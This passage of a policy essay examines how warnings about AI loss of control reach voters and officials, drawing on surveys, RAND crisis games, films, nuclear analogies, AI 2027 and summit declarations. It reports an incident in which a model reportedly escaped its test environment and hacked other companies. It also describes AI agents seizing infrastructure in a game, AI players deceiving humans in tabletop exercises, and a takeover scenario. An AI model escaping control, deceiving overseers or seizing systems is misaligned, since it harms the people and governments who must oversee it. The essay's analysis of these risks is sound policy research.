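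In both studies that used a five-point scale, reading about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms did not fall, and in the first study they rose by 0.18 points. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons, and the estimate was slightly positive in the larger third study. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so one such result is unsurprising. The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care less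 about bias or misinformation.

But people can rate every worry highly on a survey, while legislators have limited time to act on them. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants from an online panel, not from among officials, and did not ask them to divide up a budget. The distraction objection could therefore still hold for time and money. Testing this would require counting hearings, bills or research grants before and after a legislature took up existential risk.

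### Which warnings move the public

Campaigners test messages on the public because they hope that voters will press politicians to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes, in a survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

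Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. They had argued for this on psychological grounds before presenting their test, which supports less than they claim. Because the method ranks messages against each other, one theme had to come last even if every message made people want to act. A single badly chosen message could also lower a theme's ranking, as happened with mental health. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for a test meant to find out what would make people sign petitions and contact their representatives.

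A real incident may make a warning about AI acting on its own easier to accept. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that one story worked with all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including the company Hugging Face. It ended with future dangers, starting with catastrophic misuse and people using AI to gain power over others, followed by AI "all-by-itself" threatening people. Focus groups are small, and this result doesn't show whether the story would have worked as well without its ending.

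Voters strongly favour keeping AI under control when pollsters ask about it in plain terms. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a survey of 1,007 likely US voters, 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84 per cent said Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control of AI is addressed. Support for oversight varied with the framing, from a high of 78 per cent to a low of 59 per cent for national-security testing of the most capable models.

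The survey does not establish that warnings about control persuade people more than warnings about national security. The questions about control asked people to agree or disagree, a format that tends to inflate agreement, and few people would defend a powerful machine that nobody can turn off. The national-security question also proposed a particular policy, which respondents could dislike for reasons unrelated to its framing. When respondents had to choose, 66 per cent preferred mandatory standards and 21 per cent preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Green-Lowe had found much the same preference in congressional offices. Voters in the survey still chose a ban over no regulation, by 63 to 17 per cent.

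None of these tests compares extinction, national-security and loss-of-control wording with all else held equal, and none sampled officials. Results from the public may not carry over to officials, because different audiences can react differently to the same words. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites two surveys that used the one-sentence 2023 statement on extinction risk. In a July 2023 poll of US voters, 70 per cent agreed with it, compared with about 40 per cent in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Some of that gap may come from timing or from how each survey recruited respondents, but it is larger than the 19-point range that the AI Policy Institute got by changing its questions.

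Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction may put no pressure on politicians. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters in which 27 per cent thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely did not list AI, and they make up the 25 per cent of voters in the title. Wasil had found the same combination of concern and inaction among congressional aides.

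### A rogue AI in the Situation Room

Participants in a crisis exercise take the danger as given, so exercises are useful for studying what officials would do if they accepted the loss-of-control argument. The research organisation RAND has run hundreds of simulations about advanced AI for policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. In *Infinite Potential* (2025), Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025.

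The players spend two hours as senior members of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to the president. At the start, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. The game then jumps forward a week, and the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

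Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former members of the US government. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the fourth run, which had no analysts, so officials made up only 6 of the 39 players in the first three. A pattern that appeared "in all exercises" therefore depends heavily on what policy analysts think. RAND also looked for officials whose work involved AI or who had shown an interest in it, much as the Institute for Security and Technology did for its survey.

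Smith and colleagues report that in every run the players debated who was the most likely culprit. China featured prominently because the US response depended so much on whether it was involved. The players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States would have to act assertively to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might want a broad coalition that included China. If the culprit was a rogue AI, the United States would need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks.

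The players saw that these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. An official may fully accept that AI could escape and still make a disastrous choice, because an escape could look like an attack by a rival in the first days. The players identified some steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. They also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards more aggressive action, even if it was disruptive.

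In every run, the players wanted to shut down machines that might be infected. But they did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown, which would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. They also expected the emergency measures themselves to cause serious damage and wanted to know how much. So they asked for targeted shutdowns instead of a general one, and for backup systems for finance, food and health care. Smith and colleagues report no agreed limit on the damage that players would accept to stop the AI.

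Once they knew that the attacker was an AI, players in every run also wanted to strike back. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They thought a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, would help. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment that the country would need for its recovery.

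In every run, at least some players argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI, and they wanted a plan to keep developing it throughout the crisis. This gives campaigners reason to doubt that a serious incident would persuade governments to halt AI development, since the players faced a far worse incident than any that has happened.

### What the designers decide

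None of this is evidence that an AI could do what the agents in Robot Insurgency do. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI because the scenario had already let it spread so far. RAND deliberately emphasised loss of control in the scenario and gave the players a set of possible responses to discuss. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, explain that every scenario in the series represents both an acute crisis and a step towards transformative AI. Players therefore never face a world in which progress stalls or the warning turns out to be false.

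The scenario also shapes what players ask for. After Robot Insurgency, they wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly. In *Infinite Potential* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues report that proposals after another scenario, Viral Uplift, included better biological surveillance and early warning. People who have just spent two hours on a cyberattack will naturally want cyber experts, so their request is weak evidence of how they would rank that need against others. A request that recurred across very different scenarios would be stronger evidence, and RAND plans to look for such requests.

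RAND runs the exercises because it expects American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises rather than laws passed in advance. That may well be true, but as a result, players mostly respond to a disaster that has already happened. Only some runs have them consider how the government could have prevented it. The exercises therefore show more about what officials would want in an emergency than about whether they would accept the downsides of preventing one, which is the choice legislators face when considering a bill.

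Girven, a co-author of RAND's Viral Uplift report, invokes Norbert Wiener and presents the games as a test of whether society can stay in control as machines speed up. Wiener feared that a machine would act before people knew they had to stop it. The games test this only in part, because the agents in Robot Insurgency wait while the players finish their discussion. A version in which the AI kept spreading while the players talked would test his argument more closely.

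Smith and colleagues also do not report whether the players thought or acted differently once back at work. With hundreds of runs, RAND could find out by surveying everyone it invites, letting half of them play first, and surveying both halves again some months later.

### Games about a race

Intelligence Rising, another exercise, lets players explore how AI might develop instead of giving them a single emergency. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games played over four years. Races to build more powerful AI destabilised the simulated world, and the interests of companies and countries were hard to align. Players often made international agreements, but these tended to be fragile. Sudden crises could change the course of a game.

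These patterns come from systematic interviews with three senior facilitators. People who have watched dozens of games may notice things that no single player would, but they may also best remember the games that fit their expectations. The patterns also describe the games as a whole and do not isolate how officials played. Any game that gives a decisive advantage to whoever builds the strongest AI will tend to produce a race, regardless of who plays. How an agreement broke down is more informative, because it depends on the players' own choices.

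The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, runs a tabletop exercise in which people play governments, companies and the AI systems themselves. Unlike the silent agents in Robot Insurgency, these AI systems can bargain with the other players or deceive them. However, a person decides how they behave. If an AI lies about its aims and the player acting as president believes it, the game shows how a president might be fooled, but the lie is a person's guess at what an AI would do.

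## Films, historical analogies and scenarios as reference points

Loss of control and recursive self-improvement are hard to imagine from a definition, so people on every side of the debate use familiar examples. Few officials will ever play a crisis game, but most have seen a film in which a machine turns on its makers, and they know something about atomic bombs, pandemics and air crashes.

### What a ready-made picture adds

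A familiar story makes an unfamiliar claim easy to grasp. Jones and Paris (2018) note in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* that fiction conveys information memorably and leaves audiences less inclined to argue back. An aide who has seen the *Terminator* films already understands what it would mean for a computer to act against its operators.

Film stories also add details that the loss-of-control argument doesn't contain. Machines in films tend to be malicious and often have human bodies, while the argument needs only a capable system with an aim that nobody intended. Many films end with a hero beating the machine, so the audience sees people regain control, although whether they could is the point in dispute. Recursive self-improvement rarely appears, because research in a data centre is hard to dramatise. One of the few famous examples is a line in *Terminator 2* about Skynet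 learning "at a geometric rate" before it becomes self-aware.

Critics can use the same picture to dismiss the argument, as the officials who called it science fiction did. Some people also bring up a frightening story to reassure others. According to Policy Forum, scientists and their political supporters in the 1990s debates about human embryo research invoked Frankenstein and *Brave New World* more often than their opponents did, to stress what they were not doing. A defender of an AI company can likewise mention the Terminator and then point out that a chatbot has no body.

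People sometimes mention a film only as a joke. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, the political scientist Charli Carpenter suggests that silly science-fiction metaphors ease tension in arguments among policy specialists who see the stakes very differently. So a reader can't tell whether a congressional aide is worried just because the aide mentions Skynet.

### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June, the day after it opened. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct what happened next. The next Wednesday, at a meeting with his advisers and 16 members of Congress about arms talks, Reagan put down his index cards and described the plot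 in detail. He then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. Vessey returned a week later and told him that "the problem is much worse than you think". Memos and studies followed, and 15 months later Reagan signed a classified directive on computer security, NSDD-145.

It is less clear that *WarGames* caused the directive. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) justifies the policy by pointing to foreign governments that were already exploiting electronic systems. It doesn't mention the film, though a presidential directive would be unlikely to. It replaced an earlier directive, PD-24, and continued the work begun under it, so the government was extending an existing policy on protecting communications.

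Kaplan also explains why Vessey could answer so quickly. A small group of specialists had worried about the problem for more than a decade. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in April 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network and look through secret files. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer and was the directive's main author, was a friend of Ware's. He also knew that the National Security Agency had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and that others could do the same to the United States.

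Ware had advised the film's writers. They doubted that anyone could reach a military computer by telephone, and he told them that officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a port open. The film brought a neglected expert warning to the president 16 years after Ware wrote it. The record supports the claim that the film prompted Reagan's question and that the question started the studies, but it doesn't show that the government would have had no such policy without the film.

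The military computer in *WarGames* is a second danger, because it cannot tell a game from a war. In an oral history in MEL Magazine, the film's writers recall that during their research a general named Hartinger complained that the Defense Department kept urging him to "get humans out of the loop" so that it could move faster. But Reagan asked about break-ins, and the directive dealt with interception and unauthorised access, not with machines that act on their own.

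Congress also focused on the hacking in *WarGames*. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that lawmakers watched clips of the film at hearings on hacking and passed a law that later became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to Throwbacks, a site about old films, they called it "a realistic representation" of what a personal computer could do by automatic dialling. Officials responded to the part of the film for which they already had experts, evidence and a remedy, which is more encouraging for campaigners with a draft bill than for those with only a frightening story.

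The directive put the National Security Agency in charge of securing private computers as well as the government's. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, a defender of civil liberties, got Congress to pass a law overriding it.

Reagan's missile-defence plan shows what can happen when policymakers act on an imagined scenario without checking it first. New America traces much of the plan to a council of science-fiction writers and aerospace professionals. Reagan took language from the council's reports for his 1983 speech announcing the plan, and consulted his own experts little or not at all. The government spent billions of dollars and got very little effective missile defence. After seeing *WarGames*, by contrast, Reagan asked a general to find out whether the danger was real.

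### Biden and the Entity

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required leading AI developers to share safety-test results with the government. In *Biden signing new AI order*, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

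Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the film had "helped inspire" the order, citing the same remark as support. Reed had not said this, and he assumed in his remark that Biden was probably concerned before he saw the film.

The rest of the Associated Press report makes the film look even less important. Biden's science advisers and his Cabinet had each devoted two meetings to AI. In June, a month before the film reached cinemas, he told civil-society groups in San Francisco to take as long as they needed to explain their concerns. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second recording. Boak and O'Brien report that fake images and sounds led him to prioritise labelling material made by AI, a remedy for misuse.

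The film may have made an existing worry more vivid, but the evidence that it affected policy is much weaker than for *WarGames*, because nobody has reported that Biden asked a question or ordered a study as a result. The story also comes from a single aide, who was speaking to reporters as the White House announced the order.

### The Terminator and public opinion

Officials refer to the *Terminator* films to raise the subject and to dismiss it. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" when he asked what would happen once machines with artificial intelligence could kill people. In June 2023 the British technology minister Paul Scully warned that people who talked only about a Terminator-style end of humanity would miss the good that AI was doing.

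Paul Scharre, who worked on autonomous-weapons policy at the Pentagon, has wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if science fiction had not prepared them to (quoted in ICDS, 2018). Opponents of a ban similarly accuse campaigners of using the term "killer robots" to frighten people.

Carpenter and a colleague, Kevin Young, tested this claim in a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they describe in Good Authority. They varied whether the survey called autonomous weapons "killer robots". They also asked which films and series each person had seen from a list of popular titles, including some about killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards.

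Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Their opposition was stronger when the film questions came first, but only among the most devoted viewers. Respondents mostly gave moral and tactical reasons for their fears, and few cited science fiction.

The experiment randomized the order of the questions but not how much science fiction people had watched, so it can't show that films made the fans more fearful. People who already distrust machines may enjoy films about dangerous machines. The null results don't rule out small effects either. If opinion was evenly split on a yes-or-no question, comparing two groups of 500 would not reliably detect a difference of less than about six percentage points. The experiment is decent evidence against a large effect from a word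 or a reminder. It provides little evidence about how decades of such films have affected a whole country, because nearly everyone in the sample had grown up with them.

Similarly, an earlier survey by Carpenter found much the same support for a campaign to ban autonomous weapons whether or not the question used the campaign's name, which contains the words "killer robots". She argued that campaigners were channelling an existing fear, though she thought the name helped them get press coverage. However, a reply on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) describes research in which support for autonomous weapons rose when the survey presented them as more necessary.

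If the same holds for AI that escapes control, the argument "we need this to keep up with China" may affect officials more than any mention of the Terminator. This is an extrapolation, because these surveys asked the public about weapons that people choose to deploy.

### Do countries have their own AI stories?

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, worked with Kate Coughlan on *Scary Robots* (2019), a representative survey of the British public. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. The survey also described eight common visions of AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Only two, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern.

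Cave and Dihal's edited collection *Imagining AI* (2023) looks beyond Britain and America. Hollywood's influence reaches most of the world, but many countries also have much older traditions of imagining intelligent machines. In a chapter on China, Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas help explain why people there have reacted less fearfully to powerful AI, since these traditions do not place humans so far above the rest of nature. For Japan, the usual explanation combines Astro Boy, the friendly robot of post-war comics, with the Shinto belief that spirits can inhabit objects.

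Such generalisations describe traditions better than they predict opinions. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a study of attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven countries. The Japanese participants were less positive than the stereotype suggests, and the Americans were the most positive. The sample was small, and about half of it came from online communities for owners and fans of a robot dog, so the study can't reliably rank the countries. But its results don't support the idea that Japanese people love robots and Americans fear them.

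China doesn't fit a simple story either. Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration, and some Chinese scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Chinese official documents are better evidence of what officials think than an ancient philosophy, which may affect how people talk about AI but can't explain why a government changes its position within a few years.

### The atomic bomb

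Historical analogies have an advantage over films because they describe real events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*, the project behind the survey of national-security practitioners, takes its central question from the Manhattan Project. Physicists there asked whether an atomic explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, which would release more heat and ignite the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, is said to have decided that the work should stop if the chance of this was above about three in a million.

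That number comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton, so it is less reliable than its fame suggests. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculation, maintained that the reaction was impossible. Such a fire keeps burning only if the air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Edward Teller and two colleagues set out the calculations in a 1946 report and found that the losses were always greater.

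The comparison suits loss of control in that a few people racing a rival had to decide whether to take a risk on behalf of everyone else. Naming a limit in advance made them state how much risk they would accept. But the physicists had equations for what they feared, whereas nobody has one for whether an AI system will escape control, which is why the practitioners' estimates were so far apart.

The bomb test was also a single event, while AI companies release new models several times a year. If each of 50 releases carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, the total risk would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or nearly 5 per cent. An official who approves each release because its risk is tiny could end up accepting a total risk he would have refused at the start.

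A nuclear chain reaction is a closer analogy for recursive self-improvement than a bomb igniting the atmosphere. Each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others, and physicists write *k* for the average number of further splits that each one causes. With *k* = 0.9, one split leads to ten in total, including the first, and the reaction dies out. With *k* = 1.1, each generation is larger than the last, and the fiftieth generation after the first has about 117 times as many splits as the first. The equivalent of *k* for self-improvement is what Yudkowsky called the returns on cognitive reinvestment.

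The resemblance does not extend to measuring or controlling *k*. Enrico Fermi's team tracked it as they built the first reactor in 1942, and they could lower it by pushing in control rods. AI companies have no agreed way to measure the equivalent, and a slowdown in one laboratory would not slow the others.

### Arms control, pandemics and aviation

At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Seth Moulton proposed a "Geneva Conventions-like agreement" to limit what America's adversaries might do with AI at the extremes, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. The Geneva Conventions restrain people in wartime, so the comparison fits misuse by states but not a system that escapes the state that built it, since that system would not be a party to the agreement.

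Arms control treaties are a better model, since they are meant to stop states from building something dangerous. They also address the fear that a rival will cheat. Inspectors can count missiles, and they could probably find large data centres, which need a great deal of power. But a trained model is a file that someone can copy, and a better training method may exist only in a researcher's notes. A treaty that capped computing power could therefore fail to prevent self-improvement through better methods. Inspections every few months would also be too slow if each generation of AI could produce the next in weeks.

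Politics is at least as big an obstacle to AI arms control as inspection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between the United States and China, and sees little sign of an agreement.

The comparison with pandemics reaches officials mainly through the 2023 statement, which *AI Safety Briefing*, a handout for congressional offices, quotes near the top. The statement doesn't claim that the dangers work alike, but in some ways they do. Software can copy itself across borders as a virus can, and early action takes far less effort than late action. One difference is that the loss-of-control argument involves a hypothetical system that could anticipate what people will do to stop it, which a virus cannot do. Another is that people earn billions of dollars from AI, so governments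 have to weigh precautions against its benefits, which they don't have to do with a disease.

Aviation appeals to officials because it shows that strict safety rules and a profitable industry can coexist. Aircraft makers must show that any failure that would destroy an airliner is extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. As with the bridges in ControlAI's briefings, this standard depends on engineers being able to test for failure. Investigators also study each crash, and their findings improve the rules.

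Learning from crashes, as aviation does, works for AI accidents from which people recover, including the hacking incidents of 2026. It does not work for loss of control in the strict sense, because the first accident might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Self-improvement weakens the comparison further, because an aircraft certificate covers one design, and an AI system would need a new certificate each time it changed its own design.

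Some analogies replace the question of whether people can control AI with a different one. CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)* says that Abraham Lincoln asked who would benefit from westward expansion, rather than trying to settle whether it was good or bad. That question is useful for land, jobs and wealth, but it assumes that people will still be able to distribute the benefits. Those who argue that AI could escape control dispute that assumption.

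### *AI 2027* and the vice president

People who write scenarios can choose the details, and so avoid some of the unwanted associations of films. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, was written by a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who later testified to the Senate. According to its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group drew on sources including trends, expert feedback and war games. In the story, a fictional American company uses AI to automate its own research. A Chinese rival is close behind when staff find signs that the newest system is misaligned, and a small committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee races on and the AI takes over the world, while in the other the committee slows down and the company builds a system that people can control.

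The scenario joins the two arguments in a way officials can follow. Recursive self-improvement creates a hurry that leads people to ignore signs of misalignment. The scenario also presents the danger as a decision somebody in government has to make.

Adding detail makes a scenario less likely to come true, because a long chain of events is less likely than any one event in it. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of happening (0.8¹⁰). Yet readers often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim. A date in the title also makes a scenario easy to criticise if that year passes without the predicted events. That would not refute the danger, since other sequences of events, or the same one more slowly, could lead to the same outcome.

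Discussion of the scenario also drew on film. Douthat (2025) opened *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, his conversation with Kokotajlo for *The New York Times*, by asking when Skynet would be fully operational.

Later that month Douthat interviewed Vice President JD Vance, who told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control "in some way", and told Vance to leave aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario". Vance said he didn't know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." *AI #117*, a newsletter by thezvi, quotes the interview at length and adds that *Situational Awareness*, an earlier essay on the race to superintelligence, had reached Ivanka Trump.

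Readers who had hoped the scenario would change policy disagreed about this answer. Some saw it as a failure, because Vance had absorbed the idea of a race but not the lesson that racing leads to disaster. Others replied that American officials had viewed new technology as a contest with China for a decade, and that it was a big change for a vice president to treat a pause as an open question.

The second reading is fairer to what Vance said, but neither can safely be attributed to *AI 2027*. Nobody asked what he thought of the paper or whether he believed it, and nobody knows how he would have answered before he read it. His statement is good evidence that the argument reached him, which is the first degree of uptake. *AI 2027*, like *WarGames*, contained two dangers, and in both cases the politician spoke about the one his government already knew how to discuss.

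Other parts of the interview suggest that Vance had not adopted the scenario's view of the future. On jobs, he expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and compared AI to the cash machine, which he said had left America with more bank tellers than before. thezvi objects that the comparison fails once AI can also do the new jobs people would move to. Vance worried more about teenagers who prefer chatbots to people, and about a world with no cybersecurity. He had spoken to Pope Leo XIV that day about technology's effects on young people.

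By September 2026 Vance's imagery had become openly religious. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that he used the phrase on a Christian podcast when asked about the end times. He was uneasy about treating AI as a person and about certain uses of it, so the remark is not evidence that he feared losing control of it. Religious imagery can also direct attention away from loss of control. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* praises an encyclical in which Pope Leo uses the image of the Tower of Babel, and concludes that policymakers should focus on people who need help now rather than on the "theoretical horizon".

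In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group meanwhile moved from prediction to proposing a remedy, a deal among the major powers that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under the deal, the United States and China would carry out a verified slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work. On a Lawfare podcast he discussed a similar proposal as an example of "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how a policy would play out to find its weak points. This approach comes closer to what legislators ask for in briefings, though Kokotajlo conceded that the audience was "probably not going to listen".

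### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that developers cannot reliably choose the aims of the systems they train, and that a superintelligence with the wrong aims would kill everyone, most likely as a side effect of pursuing those aims. The book includes a fictional scenario, but its case rests on the general argument, so showing that one event in the story is unlikely would not refute it. Soares also made the case to a foreign-policy audience on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, which covered whether the United States, China and other countries could agree to freeze the technology worldwide.

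The clearest evidence of how officials received the book's argument comes from its endorsements. Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised President Obama on nuclear weapons, called the case compelling. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, recommended the book but remained sceptical that the current course of AI would lead to extinction, though he allowed that this might be a failure of imagination. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and both men had left government, so these remarks show only that some people with experience in national security took the argument seriously.

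The title is both the book's main asset and a liability with such readers. It fits the claim and the remedy into six words, which few policy papers do. But it states as a certainty what most officials would regard as a possibility. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent must disagree with the title, and may stop reading before noticing that even that chance would justify much of what Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to do.

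## What governments have put in writing

Officials drafting a declaration or a law have less freedom to sound alarmed than someone writing a warning, because lawyers, other departments and often other governments have to agree to the text. The text is therefore better evidence of what a government was willing to commit itself to than of what its members think.

The strength of a government's written commitment depends on whether the text names loss of control, defines it, sets a threshold for how serious a case must be, assigns someone a duty, and penalizes neglect of that duty. The same tests apply to recursive self-improvement and automated AI research.

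### Four summits, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which the UK government published. They wrote that substantial risks might come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not define these issues of control or set a threshold for their severity, and each country remained free to choose its own policies. In an early reaction posted with *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover.

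The Bletchley Declaration's wording on control is broad enough to cover anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to a system that nobody can stop. That probably made it easier for both the United States and China to sign it.

Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific in Seoul in May 2024. In a statement that the Australian government published with *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight". Their examples included deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human approval. Researchers use that phrase for a system that copies itself onto new computers, obtains resources and adjusts to changing circumstances. This is the closest any of the four summits came to mentioning self-improvement, but a system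 can adapt in this way without building a better successor.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, promised not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks within limits, according to The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024). China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join the ministers' statement.

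The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. Transformer's *Leaked*, published the week before, reported that the draft barely mentioned AI risks and that experts called it a "wasted opportunity". The final version praised the two earlier summits and promised further work on risks to the integrity of information, but did not mention losing control of AI. Business Standard reports that 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union signed, and that the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Their refusal doesn't show that they rejected the loss-of-control argument, because the statement didn't address it.

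The Paris text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), opens with a note limiting it to civil uses of AI. The previous summits had the same limit, so even the careful wording from Seoul does not apply to a military system that escapes its operators.

The weakest wording came in February 2026 in the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which the Indian embassy in Belgrade published. Governments agreed that understanding AI's "potential security aspects" was important and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk". The United States and China both endorsed the declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and international organisations,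 the embassy's copy lists 89, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

Companies also made different promises in New Delhi. They agreed to help produce evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity instead of setting limits on risk, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

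The change in these texts between 2024 and 2026 has simpler explanations than governments ceasing to believe in the danger. A text that about 90 governments and organisations can endorse will usually contain less than one agreed by 28. The hosts also changed the subject of the meetings. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

Omitting a topic from a declaration is weak evidence of what a government thinks about it, as India's case shows. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which appeared the same month as the summit. He drew attention to the report's discussion of "dangerous capability thresholds" and of safety commitments that take effect when a model reaches one. The declaration his government negotiated did not mention thresholds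 or the report.

### The safety reports and the evidence dilemma

Governments at Bletchley asked for an agreed account of the evidence, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition, published in January 2025, described loss of control as a hypothetical future situation, in nearly the strict sense defined earlier, and reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely it was.

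In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, grouping it with ordinary unreliability rather than with malicious use. They give it about eight pages, roughly as many as they give cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. The idea has gained standing since 2009, when the leading AI researchers wanted to play it down.

The report gives automated AI research no section of its own among the risks. The summary mentions it in brackets, as an example of why progress might "accelerate dramatically" before 2030. A minister who read only the summary could easily take this as a forecast about technology instead of a warning. The report also makes no policy recommendations, so it can define a risk but leaves thresholds, duties and penalties to governments.

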